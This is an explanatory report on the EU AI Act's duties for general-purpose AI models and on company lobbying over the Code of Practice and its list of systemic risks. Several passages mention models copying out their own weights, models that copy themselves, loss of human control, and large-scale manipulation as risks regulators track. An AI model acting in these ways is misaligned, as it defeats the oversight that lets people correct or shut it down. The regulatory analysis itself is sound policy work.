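# The industry campaign to delay the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models

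## What the AI Act requires of general-purpose models, and from when

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), which include the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. From late 2024, companies and trade associations worked to soften the detailed rules that the EU was preparing under that chapter, and in mid-2025 a number of them asked the EU to postpone the chapter itself. The duties for GPAI models still began on 2 August 2025, as the original Act provided. In mid-2026 the EU amended the Act through the digital omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the law.

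The high-risk rules depend on what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people for credit, and safety components in robot-assisted surgery. The GPAI rules apply to the model itself, whatever anyone later builds with it. Suppose a bank builds a credit-scoring tool on a language model that it licenses from an AI company. The AI company must meet the GPAI duties in Chapter V of the Act, and the bank must meet the high-risk duties in Chapter III if it puts the tool into service under its own name. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, but only the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the models, through its AI Office.

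### Which models and which companies

The Act defines a GPAI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. Because developers cannot measure these properties directly, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), issued about two weeks before the duties began, added a rule of thumb based on training compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model probably counts as a GPAI model if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The rule has exceptions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech does not count, even if its training took 10^24 operations, because it can perform only one kind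 of task.

These guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they do not bind companies, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The duties apply to the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. They apply whether the model is free or paid, and wherever the provider is based. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing its model on the market there.

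The Act sets heavier duties for some GPAI models, those "with systemic risk", and companies fought hardest over these duties. The Act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model.

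Legislators illustrated the idea in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. The examples in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110* include discrimination, disinformation, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The list is open-ended and covers both harms that researchers have studied for decades and harms that no one had yet observed outside a laboratory, so anyone turning the definition into a working procedure would have to choose among them.

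### What providers must do

Every GPAI provider has four main duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out in full. The provider must:

- keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, including how the company trained and tested it and what the evaluations found, and hand this to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
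- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes recognising when rightsholders have opted out of having their work mined for data;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties if they publish the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) and information on its architecture and use. The Commission reads this exemption narrowly, so a company that lets academics use a model for free but charges businesses does not qualify. Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

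*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds four more duties for those models. Providers must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The Commission reads this as covering cases where someone steals the model's weights or the model itself copies them out. Providers must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

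The Commission expects risk assessment to last from the start of a model's life until the model is no longer in use. It treats that life as beginning with the large pre-training run, when the developer builds the model's general capabilities.

Article 55 is less than a page long and omits most of what a company would need to budget for compliance. It does not specify who runs the evaluations, how many tests are enough, or how much risk a company may accept before it has to hold a model back. It also refers to "standardised protocols", which a company can follow only if someone has standardised them.

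### The compute threshold

Article 55 applies to models with high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This threshold is designed to rise as models improve, and applying it properly would require good tests of capability. Legislators used training compute as a proxy. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the Commission's rule of thumb for counting as a GPAI model.

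Estimating the figure is simple arithmetic for the most common type of language model. The guidelines give an approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of words into which developers cut the training text, and the six stands for the operations that training spends on each parameter for each token. Take a model with 300 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

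6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^25

This model is well above the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% either way, and even a figure 30% lower, about 1.9 × 10^25, would exceed it. A model with 100 billion parameters and the same training text would fall just short, at 9 × 10^24. Providers can also estimate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. Ten thousand chips that each peak at 10^15 operations a second, running for 90 days at 40% of peak, would perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

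The training compute total includes fine-tuning and the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples the developer discards. It excludes safety testing and the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities the developer distils into a smaller one. Because the parent model's training is excluded, a company could end up with a very capable small model whose counted compute stays under 10^25 floating-point operations.

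The Act has some remedies for this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as the size and quality of its training data, its number of users and the tools it can operate. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The burden of proof is on the provider, its duties continue while the Commission decides, and it cannot argue that its own safeguards have removed the risk. Whether or not it contests the classification, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. This deadline can easily fall before training starts, because companies plan their compute in advance.

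Legislators knew that compute was a crude measure of a model's capability. *Recital 111* of the Act calls it one of the relevant approximations, given the state of the art when the Act entered into force. It also calls the threshold "initial" and says the Commission should adjust it over time and add benchmarks. Companies later cited the immaturity of the science as a reason to wait, but legislators already knew about it when they chose to regulate on a rough measure and improve it later. The threshold was still 10^25 after the omnibus took effect in July 2026.

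### The Code of Practice

In EU product law, legislators usually set the goals and leave the technical detail to European standards bodies, which write harmonised standards. A company that follows these standards has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities treat it as compliant unless they can show otherwise. The Act uses this method for high-risk systems. It also provides for standards on GPAI models, but none exist. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, seven months before legislators agreed on the Act and its GPAI chapter. As of October 2026, it had still not asked for any on GPAI models.

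The Code of Practice fills that gap. Articles 53 and 55 allow providers to rely on a code "until a harmonised standard is published", and the Commission describes it as a temporary tool. Timing probably explains much of the choice, since standards take years and the GPAI duties were due to start one year after the Act entered into force. A code also suits a field in which testing methods keep changing, because the AI Office can have it revised without going back to Parliament. But using a code moved many of the decisions that would determine what Article 55 costs a company out of the legislative process and into drafting overseen by the AI Office, where companies could keep contesting them.

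The Code came out on 10 July 2025. Jones Day's *EU AI Act* (2025) lists the Code's three chapters as transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers the Article 55 duties, so it concerns only providers of models with systemic risk.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and a provider can sign only some chapters, but it gets the benefits only for those chapters. The Commission focuses on whether signatories keep to the Code, and may count their commitments in their favour when setting fines. A company that doesn't sign must still meet all its duties under the Act and show by other means how it does so, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the Code point by point. The Commission warns that such a company may face more requests for information and for access to its models. In practice, even a company that rejects the Code will probably have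 to refer to it when explaining how it complies with the Act.

A signatory does not get the presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards confer. The original Act allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" across the EU, but the omnibus removed that power when it rewrote the relevant paragraph of Article 56.

Providers of high-risk systems were promised harmonised standards, a stronger instrument than the Code, but the standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard appeared only in October 2026. Legislators cited the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. GPAI providers could not make quite the same complaint, because they had their Code before their duties began. But it came only about three weeks before, and some ten weeks after the Act's deadline for it, so they had some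 grounds to complain of short notice.

### Dates and fines

The table gives the original timetable. The Code's deadline comes from the original wording of Article 56, as reproduced on SpringLex, an EU legislation site. Most of the other dates come from the original text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, and the 2027 date for older models comes from Article 111.

| Date | What the original Act provided |
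|---|---|
| 2 May 2025 | Code of Practice due |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of GPAI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission gains its enforcement powers over GPAI providers; most high-risk duties begin |
| 2 August 2027 | GPAI models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply; duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The omnibus later changed the dates for high-risk systems but none of the GPAI dates in the table. If no code of practice had been ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have imposed common rules on all GPAI providers.

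From 2 August 2026, the Commission can demand information from a provider, evaluate its models, order it to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market, and fine it. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion.

Between August 2025 and August 2026, the duties were law but the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking them. It insisted that they still applied, and expected companies training a model above the threshold to notify it within two weeks of the start date. It was otherwise lenient. In its answers on the final Code, it promised that a signatory which had not yet implemented every commitment would count as acting in good faith during that first year. In its guidelines, it offered particular consideration to companies releasing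 their first model with systemic risk. It also promised to take into account in enforcement that outside evaluators were still a young profession whose methods might be inconsistent at first. Companies that asked for more time in mid-2025 were already due to get a year without fines and, for older models, two years before they had to comply.

### The first round, in 2023

Companies had already fought over these rules while the Act was a draft. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on GPAI models. Parliament added duties for "foundation models", the usual term at the time, in the negotiating position it adopted on 14 June 2023, and more than 150 executives responded with an open letter on 30 June. *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’* (Shin, 2023) lists the chief executives of Renault and Siemens and Meta's chief AI scientist among the signatories.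 *Byte by byte*, by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, names three people who started the letter: Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the AI company Mistral; René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus; and the investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg. The signatories wrote that companies would face "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks", and that investors and innovative firms would leave Europe. They wanted broad principles instead of detailed duties, and an expert body to adapt those principles as the technology and its risks developed. Their main argument was about competitiveness, but the proposal for an adaptable body contains an early version of the claim that fixed rules could not keep up with knowledge of the risks.

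In the autumn the dispute moved to closed negotiations between Parliament, the member states and the Commission. By October negotiators were considering a top tier of "very capable foundation models" that independent auditors would check regularly. Google asked them to reject the tier, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Microsoft had already proposed removing references to independent experts from Parliament's text, and in October it argued for rules that covered only the most capable models. The French government found the proposed duties too strict, and in November France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any binding rules for foundation models, at which point Parliament's negotiators walked out. Parliament and the Council still reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023, according to European Sources Online, and approved the text the following spring. Despite the three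 governments' opposition, the final Act has binding duties for all GPAI models and heavier ones for the top tier. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but doesn't mention independent auditors, which left the drafters of the Code to decide whether anyone else had to evaluate them.

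## How companies reached the people writing the rules

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to write the Code. They worked unpaid from September 2024 and produced three public drafts and a final text, with comments from about 1,000 participants. Model providers could comment like everyone else, but they also had their own workshops with the experts. Outside the official process, companies and their trade associations lobbied the Commission and national governments, and in April 2025 the US government wrote to the Commission to object to the Code.

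### From the call for participants to the final text

The European AI Office opened the process on 30 July 2024 with its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024). Applicants had until 25 August, less than four weeks in the middle of the summer holidays. Companies had to show that they operated in the EU or had real plans to. Civil society groups and rightsholders' organisations needed a presence in the EU and had to represent a wider group, so the AI Office advised a single publisher, for example, to go through an association. Academics could join from anywhere if they had relevant expertise.

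Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission. They formed a plenary with four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical measures against those risks, and companies' internal risk management. Participants could join as many groups as they liked. The thirteen experts chaired or vice-chaired the groups, and the AI Office required them to have no financial interest that could affect their independence. One of them was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for his work on deep learning. Three members of the European Parliament, each from a different political group, had asked how the Commission was choosing the experts and how the experts could write an adequate Code in so little time. The members still had no answer when drafting began, Euronews (2024) reported.

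The chairs' main task was to combine the participants' comments into successive drafts. Before they began writing, they had more than 430 responses to a public consultation. They also met model providers at a workshop on 23 October, three weeks before the first draft came out. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) lists the consultation and this workshop as the basis for that draft, so providers could give the drafters their views before there was a draft for others to discuss.

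The table shows how each draft went through the plenary. Most of the dates come from the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) and the calendar in its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| Draft | Published | Working groups met | Written comments closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | 18–21 November | 28 November |
| Second | 19 December 2024 | 13–17 January 2025 | 15 January |
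| Third | 11 March 2025 | Week of 17 March | 30 March |

Participants had four days, including a weekend, between the first draft and the first meeting about it. The second draft came out just before Christmas. Written comments on it were due in the middle of the week of meetings, before the sessions on governance and copyright. The AI Office had planned the third draft for the week of 17 February but released it about three weeks late, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Comments on it closed 19 days later. The chairs then revised the text without publishing another draft, and the Commission released the final version on 10 July.

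Respondents submitted written comments through an online form. ACT (2024), a trade association for app developers, has published its completed form for the first draft. Respondents rated each measure on a four-point scale, from removing it entirely to leaving it nearly as it was, and could explain their answers in up to 2,000 characters per question. Each organisation could send one reply, which the AI Office kept confidential. The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft. Anyone could read the drafts, but in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) the chairs invited written feedback only from plenary participants and official observers, through a survey sent to them. A company or charity that had missed the August deadline had no formal way to comment.

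### The workshops for model providers

The AI Office announced the separate workshops for providers in its July 2024 call. It explained that providers were the "main addressees" of the Code and that Article 56 of the Act allows the AI Office to invite all of them to help draw up the Code, while civil society, academics and other companies "may support the process". The AI Office promised transparency about the discussions, for instance by sending minutes to all plenary participants, and the Commission repeated in December that it would share the minutes. The January 2025 round took place in the week of the 20th, after written comments on the second draft had closed. By late March the workshops had reached their fourth round.

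Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate lobbying, investigated this arrangement in April 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* relies on interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous, and on confidential lobbying papers that the two groups obtained. It counts nearly 400 approved organisations in the process. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list for the provider workshops. European developers such as Mistral were also on the list. About 350 other organisations had no access to the workshops.

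Those organisations had only crowded online meetings. Participants submitted questions in advance through Slido, a polling tool, and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. They could not unmute themselves or type comments. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights group, said that participants could react to speakers only with emojis. Some could apply for a speaking slot, but the deadline sometimes passed before the document under discussion had come out. The European Commission wrote that participants in the November meetings could give verbal feedback, question the chairs and answer polls. Both accounts may be accurate, since a few people with speaking slots could give verbal feedback while hundreds of others could only vote.

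Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft. Van der Geest recalled that the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of the individual participants but did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

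The investigators' sources also said that the other participants never received the minutes of the provider workshops. If that is right, the AI Office broke its written promise to share them, which seems a more serious failing than holding the workshops. Without the minutes, the other participants could not correct or answer what the companies had told the chairs.

The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that no one had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own calendar, which lists the provider workshops as separate events.

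Google, however, complained at a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Providers did make up less than a tenth of the organisations, but the chairs did not decide by vote, and an hour in a small workshop probably gives a participant more influence than a place in an audience of hundreds. In *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper for the German finance ministry in February 2025, Google wrote that "members of civil society" led the working groups. This was misleading, because the AI Office had recruited the chairs as academics and independent experts, which its call listed separately from civil society organisations.

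There is still a reasonable case for giving providers extra time with the drafters, because providers would have to carry out the Code and know things about their own development process that few outsiders do. Microsoft gave an example in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper it sent to the German economy ministry. The draft required a provider to send the AI Office forecasts of a new model's capabilities and plans for assessing its risks four weeks after first notifying the office about the model. Microsoft objected that in most cases training would still be under way, and that later evaluations would give a much clearer picture. A drafter would want to know this before setting the deadline. However, Microsoft proposed removing the measure and moving parts of it into other commitments, which would also have saved it work. Someone without a stake in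 the outcome might have proposed a later deadline instead.

Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society at all. Providers also had leverage that no one else had, because they could refuse to sign the Code. Meta was already refusing in February 2025, five months before the final text, and Google cast doubt on its participation. One civil society representative said the Code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures and expected the drafters to concede enough to get them.

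Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl exist to oppose corporate influence, and none of the interviewees they name worked for a model provider. The Commission's own documents confirm their main finding on access, but there is more reason for caution about their claim that this access produced a weaker Code. They can show that Google and Microsoft asked for certain changes and that the third draft contained some of them, but the chairs also had hundreds of other comments and their own judgement to go on.

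### The consultants who handled the comments

The AI Office also awarded a support contract to two consultancies, Wavestone of France and Intellera of Italy, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). In its call, the Office had described such work as logistical and administrative, including "consolidating inputs". Insiders told the investigators that the consultants prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments. Hundreds of long forms came in for a single draft, so whoever summarised them could affect what the chairs noticed.

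All three organisations had ties to model providers. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a "Partner of the Year" award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the Code. Accenture, which works closely with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Each corporate member pays €15,000 to €30,000 a year and gets a say in CEPS's research priorities.

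EU financial rules tell the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could affect its impartiality. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has advised the European Parliament on conflicts of interest, told the investigators that the Commission has wide discretion here and that ties to companies do not automatically amount to a conflict. He thought the arrangement could still be a political problem, and asked whether the consultants had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked them. The Commission did not reply before the investigation was published. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, citing its clients' privacy, and the other two did not respond. The investigators found a reason for concern but gave no example of the consultants leaving out or distorting a comment.

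In June 2025 the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that they argued Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules, and that the Commission's tender had excluded bidders with conflicting interests. They could also cite a 2020 case in which the Ombudsman warned against awarding policy contracts to companies with a stake in the market they advise on.

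It is unclear what became of the complaint. In spring 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, listed three ongoing inquiries about AI. *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, in The Brussels Times, describes them without mentioning the consultants. One inquiry concerned possible gaps between the Code and the Act, for example on reporting energy use.

### Private meetings and the late text

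Google's January meeting was one of many. In the first half of 2025, large technology companies met senior Commission staff more than once per working day and members of the European Parliament about twice per working day, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies. AI was the most common subject of the Commission meetings, but SOMO's figures cover every subject and do not show how many meetings dealt with the Code.

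A more serious allegation concerns the months after March 2025, when most participants had no new text to read. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote on 30 June that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and given them "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". This would have been a much bigger advantage than the workshops, because the companies could have objected to exact wording that nobody else had seen. The claim is plausible, since Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission and Amin Oueslati worked on the AI Act at a policy organisation, so both could have heard about such meetings. But their opinion piece didn't name the companies or explain how they knew, and no other published account seems to support the claim.

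### Papers for national ministries

Companies also had reason to lobby national governments, whose representatives sit on the AI Board. The Board discussed drafts of the Code with the chairs and had to assess whether the final version was adequate. A government that accepted a company's objections could raise them there as its own.

Some of this lobbying is visible in Germany's Lobbyregister, a public register where companies file the papers they send to parliament and the federal government. Microsoft's register entry on the AI Act, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024), lists nine papers between December 2024 and March 2026, six of which went to the economy ministry before the Code came out.

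| Date sent | Length | Stage of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2024 | 4 pages | Six days before the second draft |
| 10 February 2025 | 10 pages and 2 pages | Between the second and third drafts |
| 8 April 2025 | 5 pages | Nine days after comments on the third draft closed |
| 6 June 2025 | 8 pages | Chairs revising the final text |
| 23 June 2025 | 3 pages | Chairs revising the final text |

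All six papers arrived when the official survey was closed. The timing may partly reflect when ministries were preparing their own positions. The entry covers the whole AI Act, so some of the papers may deal with other parts of it, but the April paper is entirely about the Code. It goes through the third draft measure by measure and suggests amendments, and a ministry official could have copied much of it straight into a government position. For example, it suggests limiting multilingual tests to the languages a provider claims to support and making reports of "near-misses" voluntary. It also proposes making external evaluation optional, partly because the science of evaluation is "nascent".

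Google filed six papers under Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2024). The first went to the economy ministry on 23 October 2024, the day of the first provider workshop. Another, 102 pages long, followed on 15 January 2025, the day comments on the second draft closed, so it may well be a copy of Google's survey response. In February, Google sent shorter papers to the finance ministry, the digital ministry and members of the Bundestag. The two-page summary for the finance ministry has little of the technical detail that Microsoft gave. In it, Google warns about low productivity growth and falling investment, and names carmakers, chemical companies, banks and insurers among the businesses it says the Code would burden.

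The register covers only one of 27 member states, but companies approached other governments too. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had submitted to member states. The two companies' papers used identical wording in a passage about the list of systemic risks. The two groups also obtained a paper that BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, had sent to a Swedish ministry. The paper called copyright the "make or break" chapter of the Code.

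### Trade associations and lobbying budgets

Companies could also reach the chairs through trade associations. Each organisation could submit only one form per draft, but an association counted separately from its members, so a company that belonged to several associations could have its views submitted several times.

It is not always clear whose views an association represents. In its reply to the first draft, ACT asked for ready-made templates and lighter duties for small and medium-sized businesses. SOMO reports that ACT's main funder is Apple, which was also on the list for the provider workshops. ACT told SOMO that any suggestion that its sponsors have input or authority over its positions is "false and misleading". Small developers would plausibly want templates whoever funds ACT, so the funding does not discredit the request. But it does make ACT's position weak evidence of how many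 small firms opposed the draft.

Other associations lobbied in public. Twelve of them wrote an open letter calling the third draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The German internet industry association, eco, published its *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) two days before comments closed. When the final text appeared in July, the Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025), whose members include Microsoft, welcomed its better protection of trade secrets and closer fit with the Act. BSA also once again raised the timetable for carrying out the commitments.

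Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, according to SOMO. The figure covers all EU technology policy, so it does not show how much they spent on the Code. It helps explain why a non-profit employee complained to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that the large technology firms had more policy staff than all the civil society organisations combined. Many of those organisations relied on one or two people to follow four working groups and three drafts. Even if the AI Office had opened every meeting to everyone, a company with a full policy team could have prepared for more of them.

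### The US government's letter

In late April 2025, after comments on the third draft had closed, the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. Kroet reported that a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving it. According to a Bloomberg report that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl cite, the US government called the Code excessively burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the AI Act itself. This went further than Google's February summary for the finance ministry and Microsoft's April paper, which asked for changes to the draft but not for a delay.

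The letter also carried a threat that no company could make, because President Trump had threatened tariffs on governments that tax or fine US technology companies. In February, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that EU regulation could "kill" AI. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argue that the companies had used the US government as a weapon against EU digital rules. The companies and the administration clearly wanted similar things, but the two groups do not show that any company asked for this letter.

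The Commission missed the 2 May deadline for the Code a few days later, and the AI Office told participants by email to expect the final text before August. The US government may not have been responsible for the delay. The third draft had already come out three weeks late, and publishers and other rightsholders were attacking the text at the same time for conflicting with copyright law.

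## The dispute over which risks count as systemic

The Act defines systemic risk only in general terms and leaves the Code to identify the types, which the chairs did with a list. For each risk on it, a signatory has to work out how its model could cause the harm, test the model, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. This work costs money, so companies had a reason to want a short list whatever they thought of the evidence. Civil society groups wanted discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights on the list, since companies would probably pay less attention to anything left off it.

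### Four versions of the list

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six risks that signatories would have to treat as systemic. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) merged automated AI research into the entry on loss of control, which left five. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* cut the list to four, and the same four appear in the final text, the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025).

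| Risk | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final Code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
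| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | Absent from the mandatory list, but within a required search for other risks |
| Privacy and surveillance | Optional | Optional, but providers must consider it | Optional | Same as discrimination |

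Signatories must assess mandatory risks for every model with systemic risk, even if they doubt that the model poses them. In the final Code, the entries on weapons and cyber offence cover models that make attacks much easier to carry out or much more damaging. Loss of control means humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Harmful manipulation means distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers, for example through personalised persuasion.

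Manipulation stayed on the list, but the chairs narrowed its scope early. Their first draft included disinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". The second draft focused on large-scale manipulation that depends on a model's advanced capabilities, such as interference in elections.

In the first draft, the chairs asked what criteria they should use to decide whether a risk is systemic, and they published their answer in the second. Some criteria came from the Act's definition, and others concerned the nature of the harm, such as whether it could spread quickly or would be impossible to reverse. The chairs also considered whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether a model provider could meaningfully assess it, and whether existing work had shown that at least some aspects of it could be assessed. They used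 these criteria to choose all five risks in the second draft, so in December 2024 they evidently thought providers could assess both discrimination and loss of oversight.

The Code's drafters dropped the practical questions from the third draft, explaining that the answers might change and might depend on each signatory's situation. From then on, the Code contained no test of whether a risk was measurable enough to be on the list.

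### Were some of the risks too speculative?

Some of the clearest complaints about weak evidence came from outside the large AI companies. Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models, objected to the first draft for giving too much space to "remote and speculative risks" that large developers had defined. In *EU AI Act: Systemic Risks in the First CoP Draft Comments* (2024), the company warned that work on these risks would draw effort away from those "more grounded in recent evidence". It also objected to testing models without regard to the context in which people use them. It wanted the chairs to reconsider the whole approach and put more weight on transparency and shared evidence.

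The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, similarly wrote in December 2024 that loss of control lacked clear evidence. CDT did not sell AI models and later campaigned for a longer list of fundamental rights risks, so its doubt is unlikely to have been an attempt to avoid regulation.

Hugging Face has commercial interests, and many of the developers on its platform are small. It complained partly that the list suited the largest companies, and the complaint has some merit. According to the chairs, AI companies already commonly published safety frameworks, documents explaining how they manage severe risks. A company that had a framework for weapons and cyberattacks would have less new work to do on those risks than on discrimination. This may help explain why Microsoft's April 2025 paper for the German economy ministry neither asked the chairs to remove weapons,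 cyber offence or loss of control nor called any of them speculative, though it asked for many other cuts.

The chairs responded to the evidence problem by invoking the precautionary principle, which in EU law allows authorities to act against a serious threat before scientists have fully established it. They added it in the second draft and kept it in the final Code, "particularly for systemic risks" on which the data are too poor for a complete assessment. In all three drafts they also wanted stricter measures for "uncertain risks of severe harm". On this view, thin evidence is no reason to leave loss of control off the list, because a regulator that waits for clear evidence may be too late to prevent harm that could be irreversible.

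This is a reasonable answer to CDT's point, but only a partial one to Hugging Face's. The precautionary principle can justify looking into an uncertain risk, but it gives a company with a limited budget no way to decide how to divide its spending between that risk and harms that are already happening. Hugging Face repeated its objection to the list in March 2025, two days after the third draft came out, but neither it nor CDT got loss of control removed. Its *EU AI Act: Comments on the Third Code of Practice Draft* (2025) welcomed the chairs' plans to update the Code regularly, because companies could then concentrate on immediate concerns instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead.

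### Microsoft's request on manipulation

In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft proposed moving harmful manipulation, one of the four remaining risks, from the mandatory list to an appendix that signatories would only be encouraged to consider. It argued that manipulation does not depend specifically on a model's most advanced capabilities and is "especially difficult to measure at the model level" because so much depends on the product. It added that Article 5 of the Act already bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques.

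The point about measurement has some merit. A coding assistant and a companion app that remembers a lonely user's secrets and sends messages at night can run on the same language model. The danger of manipulation is very different in the two products, and a test of the bare model would miss most of the difference. But context also matters for cyber offence, because a model with access to hacking tools can do much more than one that only answers questions, and Microsoft did not ask to move that risk. A provider can also learn something about persuasion before anyone builds a product, for instance by measuring whether volunteers change their minds during a long conversation with the model. The final Code requires signatories to consider foreseeable products when they assess a model.

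The argument based on Article 5 is weaker because the article bans certain AI systems but does not require model providers to check, before release, how good their models are at manipulating people. If a provider doesn't check, a company building a product with the model may not discover its ability to manipulate people until the product is in use.

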